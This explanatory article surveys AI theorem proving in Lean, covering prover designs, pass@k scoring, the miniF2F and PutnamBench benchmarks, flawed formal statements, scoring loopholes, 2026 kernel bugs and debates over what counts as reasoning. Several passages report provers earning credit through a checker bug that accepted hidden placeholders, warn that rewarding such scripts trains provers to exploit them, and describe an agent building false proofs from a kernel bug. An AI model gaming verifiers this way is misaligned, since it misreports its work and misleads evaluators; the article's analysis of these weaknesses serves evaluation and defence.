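# Theorem proving as a test of reasoning in AI systems, and whether synthetic training data inflates the scores

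## How AI systems prove theorems and how they are scored

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find mathematical proofs. The field is about as old as artificial intelligence. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic, and in 1965 John Alan Robinson introduced resolution, a single inference rule that many later programs are based on (see the survey *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). A parallel line of work produced proof assistants, software that checks each step of a proof that a person writes in a formal language. Since about 2020, researchers have been using language models to write these proofs instead.

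Theorem proving has become a popular test of reasoning in AI systems because a proof assistant rejects any proof with a gap in it. Most mathematics tests for language models compare only the final number with the correct one, and a model can reach that number through a faulty argument. However, developers train many theorem-proving systems on theorems that programs or other models composed, so a high score may partly reflect training on similar material.

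### A theorem in Lean

Most current AI provers write in Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. The short file below proves a statement from the 1988 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, that every composite number has the form xy + xz + yz + 1, with x, y and z positive integers. It follows the sample proof on the website of *PutnamBench*, a collection of Putnam problems, with the notation slightly rearranged.

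```
import Mathlib

theorem composite_form (a b : ℤ) (ha : 2 ≤ a) (hb : 2 ≤ b) :
    ∃ x y z : ℤ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      a * b = x * y + x * z + y * z + 1 := by
  refine ⟨a - 1, b - 1, 1, ?_, ?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  · linarith
  · linarith
  · norm_num
  · ring
```

The formal statement runs from `theorem` to the `:=` sign. It states that suitable x, y and z exist for any integers a and b that are each at least 2 (assumptions `ha` and `hb`). The proof comes after `by` and is a list of tactics, which are commands that transform the current goal. The `refine` tactic sets x, y and z to a − 1, b − 1 and 1. This leaves four goals, one for each `?_`. The first three are that the chosen values are positive, and the last is the equation. `linarith`, a procedure for linear inequalities, derives a − 1 > 0 from a ≥ 2 and does the same for b. `norm_num` evaluates 0 < 1. `ring` proves the equation by multiplying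 out both sides.

The proof contains only one idea, the choice of values, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found it. If the model had tried a, b and 1, the right-hand side would have been ab + a + b + 1, and no tactic could have closed the last goal.

Tactics can be long and complicated programs, and Lean does not rely on their being correct. Each one contributes part of a fully explicit proof, and the kernel, a small core program, checks the complete proof against the rules of the logic. A bug in `ring` can therefore make a valid proof fail, but it cannot by itself make the kernel accept a false theorem. Mathlib, the community library that the first line imports, supplies `linarith` and `ring` along with thousands of definitions and proved results that a new proof may cite. Lean also provides `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. A file that contains it still compiles, with a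 warning, so an author or a model can test the outline of an argument before filling in the parts.

### How provers search for proofs

The earliest language-model provers built proofs step by step. The model was given the open goals and proposed several possible steps, called tactics. A search program ran each tactic in Lean, stored the resulting goals, and returned to the most promising ones until no goal was left. *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) tested such a prover, a 700-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-f trained on Mathlib's proofs. It tried 16 tactics on each set of open goals and could expand up to 128 sets per search. On competition problems, a single search succeeded 24.6% of the time. A comparison program that ran a fixed list of tactics without a model succeeded 18.0% of the time.

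One problem that shows what the model contributed is to prove that ab ≤ 1 given a² + b² = 2. The tactic `nlinarith`, which handles some nonlinear inequalities, fails on it unaided. GPT-f called the same tactic but supplied three facts, that a², b² and (a − b)² are never negative, and the tactic then finished the proof in one line. (The last fact is enough on paper, since it gives 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2.) Google DeepMind's AlphaProof belongs to the same family, with a more elaborate tree search and a learned estimate of which positions lead to a proof. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the level of a silver medal.

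Whole-proof generation uses no search tree. The model reads the statement, often reasons at length in ordinary language, and then writes the entire script, which Lean accepts or rejects. Because a single error makes Lean reject the script, developers sample many attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model from 2025, generated up to 8,192 per problem for its best published result. Some later provers, such as Goedel-Prover-V2, also give the model Lean's error messages so that it can repair its script.

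For harder problems, developers began to build agent systems that split the theorem into lemmas. The pipeline in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, first tries to write a whole proof. If that fails, the model drafts a main argument that relies on several helper lemmas, each with `sorry` in place of its proof, and Lean confirms that the main argument holds if the lemmas do. The prover then works through the lemmas one at a time and can use those it has already proved. Aleph Prover, designed to verify software, works on a larger scale. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that its average proof of a Putnam problem has 924 lines and 18 lemmas or theorems, and takes about 2,500 calls to Lean.

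Some of this machinery may be unnecessary. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models a file to edit, tools for searching Mathlib and Lean's feedback after every change, and kept them working until they succeeded or reached a spending limit. The instructions advised the model to break complex problems into lemmas, but the surrounding program imposed no plan or division of work. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, this setup solved 670 of 672 Putnam problems in one run each. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, it solved 598. Goedel-Architect, a system that maps out lemmas and assigns agents to prove them, had solved 597 over four attempts. Models seem to be taking over planning that developers once wrote into the surrounding program.

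### What pass@k measures

Because a prover can try again at almost no risk, its score depends on how many tries it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a prover has probability p of proving a given theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

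A prover that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a theorem has about a 48% chance (1 − 0.98^32) of finding at least one proof in 32 attempts.

In practice nobody knows p. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a figure that is too low on average, as Chen and colleagues (2021) explained in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper behind the standard estimator. Their remedy is to run n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and compute

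1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n. The fraction is the chance that a random batch of k, drawn from the recorded attempts, contains no success. With 2 successes in 100 attempts and k = 32, the estimator gives 54%, while the plain formula with p = 0.02 gives 48%. The estimator still assumes that the n attempts are independent draws from the model, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses because evaluators sometimes apply the formula to things that are not attempts at all.

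A benchmark score is an average over problems, so the average success rate on a single attempt doesn't determine the score at 32 attempts. A rate of 2% per attempt rises to 48% at 32 attempts only if every problem is equally hard for the prover. If the prover always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the others, its pass@32 is still 2%.

The measure works even less well for agent systems, because an attempt no longer has a fixed size. Moalla and colleagues point out that one attempt may include 16 revisions of the plan in Goedel-Architect, or 50 rounds of work in AxProverBase, yet both are reported as pass@1. They recommend reporting the cost per problem instead. Without that figure, comparisons between published scores are rough at best.

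### miniF2F and PutnamBench

Two collections of problems have dominated the field. Zheng and colleagues released miniF2F in 2021 with 488 formal statements, split evenly between testing and development. The 244 test problems consist of 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 60 from the American contests AMC and AIME, 130 from MATH (an existing set of school-competition exercises), and 34 that the team collected or wrote. Most of the problems are in algebra, number theory and inequalities, because geometry and combinatorics were hard to express in the proof assistants of the time. When the original question asks for an answer ("find all n such that..."), the formal statement usually supplies it, so the prover only has to show that it is correct. Zheng and colleagues concede that this can be much easier.

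Over four years, scores on the test half rose from under a third of the problems to nearly all of them. Most of the figures below come from Jiang and colleagues' table, and one is a newer result.

| First public | System | Solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | GPT-f, with extra training on Lean proof data | 29.2% | 8 searches |
| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 63.5% | 32 tree searches of 6,400 generations |
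| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | 8,192 whole proofs |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | 99.6% | no fixed total |
| March 2026 | *LongCat-Flash-Prover* | 97.1% | 72 attempts |

Seed-Prover solved 243 of the 244 problems. LongCat-Flash-Prover scored highest among the listed models whose weights anyone can download. A much smaller open model, the 32-billion-parameter prover in *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reached 93.0% in June 2026 without repairing failed proofs. The rows differ in computing budget, Lean version and sometimes the wording of the statements, so they show a trend, not a ranking of the systems. Moalla and colleagues left miniF2F out of their tests because they judged that modern models have essentially saturated it.

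*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was meant to stay difficult for longer than earlier benchmarks. It uses problems from the Putnam competition, which is so hard that the median entrant typically scores zero out of 120. The team translated 640 of these problems into formal statements by hand, and the Lean version has since grown to 672. About 60% of the problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. The benchmark keeps these answers separate from the theorems, so evaluators can either give the prover the answer or require it to find one. When Tsoukalas (2024) announced the benchmark that July, all the methods the team had tried had together solved one of the 640 Lean problems. The team published no proofs, hoping to keep them out of future training data.

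Aleph Prover had solved 500 of the benchmark's 672 problems by the end of November 2025 and 668 by 6 January 2026. It completed the set on 25 August 2026, at an average of about $74 per problem. It also found 28 formal statements that did not match the English originals, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted the corrections. Moalla and colleagues later completed the set for an estimated $17.86 per problem, after giving GPT-5.5 eight further tries at each of the last two problems. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the official leaderboard listed four systems with full marks when the answers were given: Aleph, Humanfia, NEAR AI and Forall. A fifth, Midas Prover, had full marks without them.

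Specialised open provers score far lower. LongCat-Flash-Prover solved 41.5% of PutnamBench with up to 220 attempts per problem, and the prover of Leang and colleagues solved 93 problems, or 14%. Their scores on miniF2F, an easier benchmark, differ by only four points. A miniF2F score in the nineties is evidently a poor predictor of how a prover will do on PutnamBench.

### Why developers make their own theorems

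Language models learn to write prose and computer code from an enormous stock of human examples, but people have written far fewer formal proofs. Mathematicians write for readers who can fill in routine steps, and few have reason to spell out every step for a machine. Even stating a problem formally takes time. Zheng and colleagues found that a trained person needed about 15 minutes to formalise one competition problem and about half that time to review it. At that rate, one person would need about 150 working years to formalise and review 800,000 statements, without proving any of them. CoqGym, one of the larger human-written collections of the period, held 71,000 proofs, many about the inner workings of particular software libraries.

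Since Lean can check a proof without human help, a model can produce its own training examples, and the developer can keep the ones that pass. Leang and colleagues built a set of roughly 800,000 verified examples this way. For most of it, one model translated problems from ordinary language into Lean (autoformalisation), and another check discarded translations that had drifted from the source. An existing prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, then made two attempts at each statement, and the example went into the training set if Lean accepted either proof. Models also composed variants of the problems, and a later round of rewriting brought the total to about two million. Other developers use different generators, but they too spend some computing time on each theorem instead of an expert's afternoon.

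The method also limits the prover's training data to theorems that one model could write and another could already prove, and many of these descend from the same contests that supply the benchmarks. The general-purpose models now at the top of PutnamBench are even harder to assess, because their developers disclose little about the training data. Moalla and colleagues say that they cannot measure how much exposure to the benchmarks helped. There is at least one reason to suspect that such exposure raises scores. When Leang and colleagues rewrote the miniF2F test problems into related statements, every prover they tried lost accuracy, including their own, though some of the new statements may have been harder. If a prover solves 93% of a benchmark after training on two million theorems from a generator, it is unclear how well it would do on theorems that the generator could not have produced.

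## What a machine-checked proof certifies

A benchmark counts a problem as solved when Lean accepts the prover's script. To get from there to the claim that the system solved the problem, a reader has to assume three things:

1. The kernel is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs.
2. The formal statement expresses the original problem.
3. The scoring software gives credit only when the kernel has accepted a proof of that statement, without extra assumptions.

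Each assumption has failed in at least one documented case. Errors in the formal statements are by far the most common.

### Statements that differ from the problem

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet (371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks), FormalMath (5,560 problems from school to university level), CombiBench (100 problems in combinatorics) and ProverBench (325 problems). Other teams have ported and corrected several of these, so the audit covered 13 versions with about 10,000 problems. The team wrote programs that checked each formal statement for known hazards and produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 also have a mechanical certificate of a defect, such as a set of numbers that refutes the theorem.

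Neither figure is an error rate. The audit counted each version separately, so the same defect can appear several times. Most of the 4,833 findings are warnings about operations that may be harmless in context. On ProverBench, a language model given the context filtered out about a third of the warnings it reviewed. Half of the 398 certified cases are axioms (statements assumed without proof) in a single benchmark, ProverBench.

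Many of the warnings concern arithmetic. Lean gives every operation a value, even where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined, so 2/0 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. One FormalMath problem defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive integers a and b. The problem is to prove that N contains all of M and more, which is true because b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1. But the Lean version uses only natural numbers, so b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3. The smallest member of N is then 5, while M still contains 2, so the formal statement is false and no prover can prove it.

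A missing condition can instead make a problem trivial. One exercise is to prove that every group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a subgroup whose size is the highest power of p that divides the size of the group.) Since 312 = 2³ × 3 × 13, a student would try p = 13. By Sylow's theorems, the number of Sylow 13-subgroups divides 24 and leaves remainder 1 on division by 13, so there is exactly one. It is normal because no other subgroup has the same size. The formal statement requires some number p but omits the conditions that p is prime and divides 312. A prover can therefore choose p = 1, which gives the subgroup containing only the identity element, and that subgroup is always normal. This proof needs none of the counting, and the kernel would rightly accept it.

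Some omissions leave the theorem true. Another ProofNet exercise, from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook, concerns a linear map on a finite-dimensional space V. It asks for a subspace that shares only the zero vector with the map's null space and has the same image as all of V. The Lean version omits the requirement that V be finite-dimensional, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues call essential. But the more general result also holds, given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms.

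A statement can also be vacuous, meaning that its assumptions contradict each other. An early version of CombiBench contained such a statement, based on a problem about an infinite periodic word in the letters a and b. The problem assumes that N is the word's minimal period, the shortest shift that leaves the word unchanged, and that N is greater than 2ⁿ. The formal version expressed "minimal" by assuming that no number smaller than N is a period. But a shift by 0 leaves any word unchanged, so Lean's definition counts 0 as a period smaller than N, which contradicts that assumption. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could prove the theorem in a few lines without doing any combinatorics. Requiring the smaller number to be positive fixes the statement, and the benchmark has since been corrected.

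### How repairs move the scores

Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with certified defects from four datasets and corrected them by hand. The flawed versions were unprovable, so both provers they tested had scored zero. On the corrected versions, the small DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, so the unprovable problems had been lowering the scores. In ProofNet, where the main defect was overly weak statements, the corrections lowered the pass rates, although the paper doesn't give figures.

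*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared the Lean versions of all 488 miniF2F problems with the originals and found discrepancies in more than half. For example, one problem from the 1981 International Mathematical Olympiad defines a function f step by step and asks for the value of f(4, 1981). The usual Lean version requires only a proof of the rule that leads from f(4, y) to f(4, y + 1).

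The team corrected over 300 Lean statements, including 16 that were unprovable, and released two new versions of the benchmark. The simpler version still gives the prover the answer. The competition version restores the original form of the Olympiad and AMC problems, so the prover may have to find the answer or pick it from a list. With 32 attempts per problem, all five provers scored lower on both versions than on the uncorrected benchmark.

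| Prover | Original test half | Repaired, simpler version | Repaired, competition version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

The simpler version shows the effect of the errors better, because the competition version also requires finding the answers. On the simpler version, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 13 fewer of the 244 problems than on the original. It gained 5 among the 13 problems that had been unprovable and lost 17 among the 85 that the original had made too easy, which accounts for nearly all of the change. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 19 fewer problems, but its net loss in these two groups was only 2, from gaining 8 and losing 10. The rest may come from edits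 to other problems or from chance differences between runs.

Repairs like these still depend on people who know both the mathematics and Lean. When Ospanov and colleagues checked translations by the autoformalisation system Herald, an automated judge passed 97.5% of those for the original test half, while human experts passed 62.7%. Language models are more useful for flagging possible errors for people to check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, a set of problems with known errors. It found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real.

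### What the scoring software lets through

Even when the theorem is stated correctly, the scoring software can accept something that isn't a proof. The best-documented case involves `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a result that closes the current goal. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, it could close the goal with a hidden `sorry` and log no error. Lean normally warns about `sorry` only when it processes the finished theorem. If the script also contained a certain kind of type error, Lean stopped before that point, so it issued no warning and never sent the theorem to the kernel. Software that checked only for error messages recorded a success.

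Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe at least three DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs that benefited from the faulty check, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. One of the Putnam problems is to prove that ab ≤ n, where a and b are the dimensions of a block of ones inside a special n × n matrix. The model's script called `apply?` at the step that states this inequality. A handful of such proofs barely changes a benchmark score, since one problem on the miniF2F test half is worth 0.4 percentage points. The larger risk is in training, because a developer who uses the same check to reward a prover will teach it to write more such scripts.

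An extra axiom has a similar effect. If a problem file declares the desired result as an axiom, the prover only has to cite it. Even a true axiom can remove part of what the prover has to prove. The audit's example states that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1. This is true because −a/(1 + a) equals 1/(1 + a) − 1, but the prover no longer has to show it. An unfinished theorem can cause the same problem, because Lean lets later code cite a statement whose proof is only `sorry`.

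The tactic `native_decide` adds a different kind of assumption. Some statements can be settled by calculation, and with the ordinary `decide` tactic, the kernel does the calculation. `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation into machine code and runs it, and the kernel accepts the result through a special axiom. This is faster, but the proof then depends on Lean's whole compiler being correct, and compiler bugs have produced proofs of False, the statement that is never true.

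Lean's command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, so it exposes extra axioms, `sorry` and `native_decide`. It can't rule out tampering with Lean itself. In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommend a stricter tool, comparator. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the evaluator writes the theorem in a trusted file, and the prover submits the same theorem with a proof. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox and exports the result. It then checks that the statement and every definition behind it match the trusted file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the exported proof. By this description, a script like the `apply?` ones should fail, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues list that bug among the problems comparator does not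 address.

When a task requires the prover to supply an answer, Comparator can't check whether that answer is acceptable. Suppose the task is to settle the Riemann hypothesis by defining a proposition X and proving that the hypothesis holds exactly when X does. The evaluator wants X to be "true" or "false", but a prover could define X as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Reservoir's documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, for every task of this type. A prover could use the same trick on PutnamBench when evaluators withhold the answers.

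### The kernel bugs of 2026

A kernel bug is the most serious failure in principle, because a kernel that accepts one contradiction will accept any theorem. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 eventually leads from any positive integer to 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it.

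*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains why the disproof was invalid. Lean users can define new types of data, including types nested inside other types. When the kernel processed a nested type, it built an auxiliary version that dropped any unused parameters, and never checked what they contained. An ill-formed expression in one of those parameters could lead to a proof of False. An earlier stage of Lean catches the bad expression in an ordinary file, so the attack needed code that passed the definition straight to the kernel. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

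Users can also recheck a Lean proof with a separately written kernel. The main one, nanoda, accepted the false disproof too. It did check the neglected parameter, but the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which the disproof also exploited. De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that independent checking still works, since the attack needed two different bugs in two programs. But Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through.

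Within weeks, an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, used AI to search for further mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of those in the first batch. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists more from August. In one, the kernel combined stored results about which expressions were equal in a way that made its verdicts depend on the order of the checks. An OpenAI agent used this bug to construct two false proofs, and nanoda rejected both. But nanoda accepted a false proof based on another August bug. A second kernel evidently helps, although it can share a mistake with the first.

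Lean's developers have since tried to rule out such mistakes by proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, released in October, that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, provided that a certain form of set theory is consistent. Claude models wrote the program and the proof under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The official kernel checked the consistency proof, so some circularity remains. A bug in Lean's compiler could also still affect con-leche. To reduce this risk, Breitner had AI translate the program into Rust and proved that the translation follows the original algorithm. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians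 used con-leche to check it.

Little evidence suggests that kernel bugs have affected benchmark scores. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. However, an agent can benefit from a bug without looking for one. The `apply?` scripts may have been accidents, but they still counted as proofs.

### Buzzard's four questions

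In the Xena Project post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions to ask about any claim that Lean has checked a theorem. The post is aimed mainly at AI-generated code.

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample, and the statement can't be proved even though Lean accepts it as well formed.

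Compiling a proof can be a practical obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of the real theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to say anything about the proof until the company lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Buzzard's main example is a collection of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 290 of them came with Lean code, but this does not always mean that Lean has checked the main result. In around 38 of those papers, or roughly one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. Buzzard adds that nobody has yet systematically asked all four questions about the whole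 collection, and that he has no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail.

For advanced mathematics, even reading the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had checked them carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. It is good evidence against some mistakes, because if the definitions left out one of the groups, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. It is weaker evidence against a definition so broad that the theorem becomes easy.

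Another website, Artificial Wasteland, applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files in *The Footprint Moved*. Six kernels accepted every file. The newest version of Lean could no longer compile two of them, and eight theorems now relied on an axiom that the site had not listed. Thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. The sample is small, but as in the benchmark audits, most of the problems were mismatches between words and code, and none were in the kernel.

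### Which errors raise scores and which lower them

An error raises a score if it makes a problem easier or gives credit without a proof. Examples are contradictory assumptions, weakened goals, extra axioms, the `apply?` bug and a successful attack on the kernel. An error lowers a score if it makes a true theorem false or stops a good proof from compiling, as can happen when evaluators use a different version of Lean. A missing condition can do either. Leaving out that p is prime made the group theory exercise trivial. A CombiBench problem asks for a proof that the midpoints between 997 points in the plane include at least 1,991 different points. It once left out that the 997 points are distinct, which made the statement false, because there is only one midpoint if they all coincide.

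Because the two kinds of error partly cancel, a benchmark with many errors can still give a roughly correct total, but that total would be a poor guide to which problems a prover can solve.

Neither kind of error depends on where the training data came from. The statement about periodic words has a trivial proof whether a prover learned from human proofs or from synthetic theorems, and the statement about M and N has no proof in either case. Evaluators can therefore find and fix these errors by examining only the benchmark and the scoring software. Provers differ, however, in how much they gain from such errors. On the 45 test problems that miniF2F had simplified most, Goedel-Prover-SFT solved 20 fewer after the repairs, while Goedel-Prover-V2 solved only 6 fewer.

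For the same reason, a lower score on a repaired benchmark is weak evidence that a prover had seen the old problems in training. Many of the repaired problems are harder, so a prover that had never seen miniF2F would probably also score lower on them.

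## What counts as reasoning in such a test

When the kernel accepts a proof of a correctly stated theorem, the theorem follows from the axioms. It is less clear what the proof reveals about the system that wrote it, partly because people use the word "reasoning" in three ways:

- Outcome: a system reasons if it produces valid arguments, by whatever means.
- Generalisation: a system reasons if it solves problems unlike the ones it practised on.
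- Process: a system reasons if it works through the steps of an inference internally, instead of, say, looking up the answer.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, traces the first two to the early years of AI. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined the field as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. This definition concerns only outcomes, as does pass@k, which counts accepted proofs regardless of how the prover found them. John McCarthy, by contrast, wanted machines that could handle tasks they had never seen and that nobody had prepared them for. Mathematics has its own outcome standard. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A proof found by luck meets this definition as fully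 as any other, because the definition doesn't mention an author.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematical discovery, uses the process meaning. It suggests a working definition of reasoning in which a system grades its own intermediate steps as well as its final answer. The essay credits this ability partly to GRPO, a training method that samples several attempts at a problem and reinforces the better ones. But GRPO does not have to grade steps. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used it with a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the whole proof and 0 if not, plus a penalty early in training for leaving out planned lemmas. A model may learn to check its steps under such a reward, because checking helps it finish the proof, but a rising score doesn't establish that it has.

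### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block gave the best-known argument that good outcomes are not enough to show intelligence. In his example, a judge types messages to a machine for an hour. The number of conversations that fit into an hour is enormous but finite, so a team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's side is sensible. After each message, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

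A similar machine could store a proof of every provable statement that fits on one page of Lean code. It would get full marks on miniF2F, and the kernel would rightly accept every proof. A program could even do this without stored proofs, by writing out every possible text in order of length, submitting each one to Lean and stopping at the first that Lean accepts. With unlimited time, it would prove every provable statement.

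The obvious objection is that nobody could build such machines. Block estimates that there are around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute. This reply works less well for benchmarks, which test real systems with limited storage and time.

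Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had made those limits part of their account of intelligence. They held that the task of intelligence is to prevent search from growing exponentially as each extra step multiplies the number of possibilities. Block replies that if a system only has to postpone this growth long enough to pass the test, a cleverly compressed lookup machine might qualify. Requiring the system to avoid it altogether might exclude people, since human thinking may also only postpone it. He adds that anyone who adopts this condition has already accepted his main point, because the condition concerns how a system produces its answers.

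*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes the argument and holds that the lookup machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. On that view, a good enough behavioural test could reveal that lack without anyone examining how the machine works.

In one of Block's smaller examples, which is closer to what real provers might do, a man plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but the ability is his opponents'. A prover's work can likewise show someone else's ability if it reproduces a proof from its training data or calls a tactic whose designers have already solved that type of problem.

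### How training data can buy skill

Chollet's argument uses a program that could actually be built. It stores situations with the right response to each, and answers a new situation with the response to the most similar stored one. The program performs badly with few examples, but with enough of them it can master any task for which someone can generate unlimited training data, such as a video game. It improves because every new situation now closely resembles a stored one, while its ability to generalise stays the same. Chollet concludes that developers can "buy" skill with data or built-in knowledge, and that this skill hides how well the system generalises.

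His example from the time was OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of simulated play. It beat top players, but within days of its public release, players below champion level had found strategies that beat it reliably. He also describes an earlier mistake about chess. In 1973 Newell wrote that chess involves reasoning, search, planning and several kinds of learning. Chess does involve these in people, but programmers later built champion-level machines that relied on fast search and could do little besides play chess.

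For Chollet, then, a high score on a task the developers knew in advance is poor evidence of intelligence. He proposes to measure how efficiently a system turns its knowledge and experience into new skills, allowing for how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a response in dialogue form, doubts that intelligence is only this efficiency but agrees that the efficiency is one manifestation of it.

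Chollet's worry applies unusually well to formal theorem proving, because a generator and a proof checker can together produce correct examples up to the limit of a developer's computing budget. However, his stored-response program works only if similar situations have similar answers. Similar mathematical statements often don't, since changing a single sign can make a true statement false. Training data should therefore improve skill most on families of problems that share one method of proof.

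### Can a prover memorise or guess its way through?

The main argument that provers reason is that a system must be working proofs out if it regularly proves theorems it has not seen. There are far too many theorems to memorise, and a long proof has too many places to go wrong for anyone to guess it.

A model that has learned a template can solve problems it hasn't memorised. There are infinitely many exercises of the form "if 3x + 7 = 22, find x", and one call to `linarith` solves any of them. Ren and colleagues report that the largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 128 of the 130 miniF2F test problems that come from school-competition exercises, but only 10 of the 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This gap alone doesn't prove that the model used templates, because the exercises are also easier. But they make up more than half of the benchmark, and any large training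 set contains many similar problems.

Ren and colleagues also describe what looks like a learned trick. A small version of their model, writing proofs without preliminary reasoning, solved 13 Putnam problems that the largest version had missed. It often used the same two library items about the sizes of finite sets, `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`. The team presented this as a skill the model discovered through reinforcement learning. But some of the 13 may not be proofs, because the team used a version of Lean with the `apply?` bug, which accounts for at least two of the model family's Putnam successes.

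Guessing is easier to rule out, at least for long proofs. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, with 50 plausible commands at each step. That gives about 10¹⁷ possible scripts. If only one works, 8,192 random scripts have about a 1 in 12 trillion chance of including it. Even if a thousand work, the chance is only about 1 in 12 billion. A prover that finds such proofs must pick the right steps far more often than chance, although it could have learned to do so from very similar examples.

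### What large budgets add

Ren and colleagues measured how much a prover gains from more attempts. The table gives the miniF2F scores of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the small version of their model, when it writes only the proof and when it first reasons at length in ordinary language.

| Attempts per problem | Proof only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 58.6% |
| 32 | 68.0% | 75.6% |
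| 1,024 | 73.2% | 79.9% |
| 8,192 | 75.0% | 82.0% |

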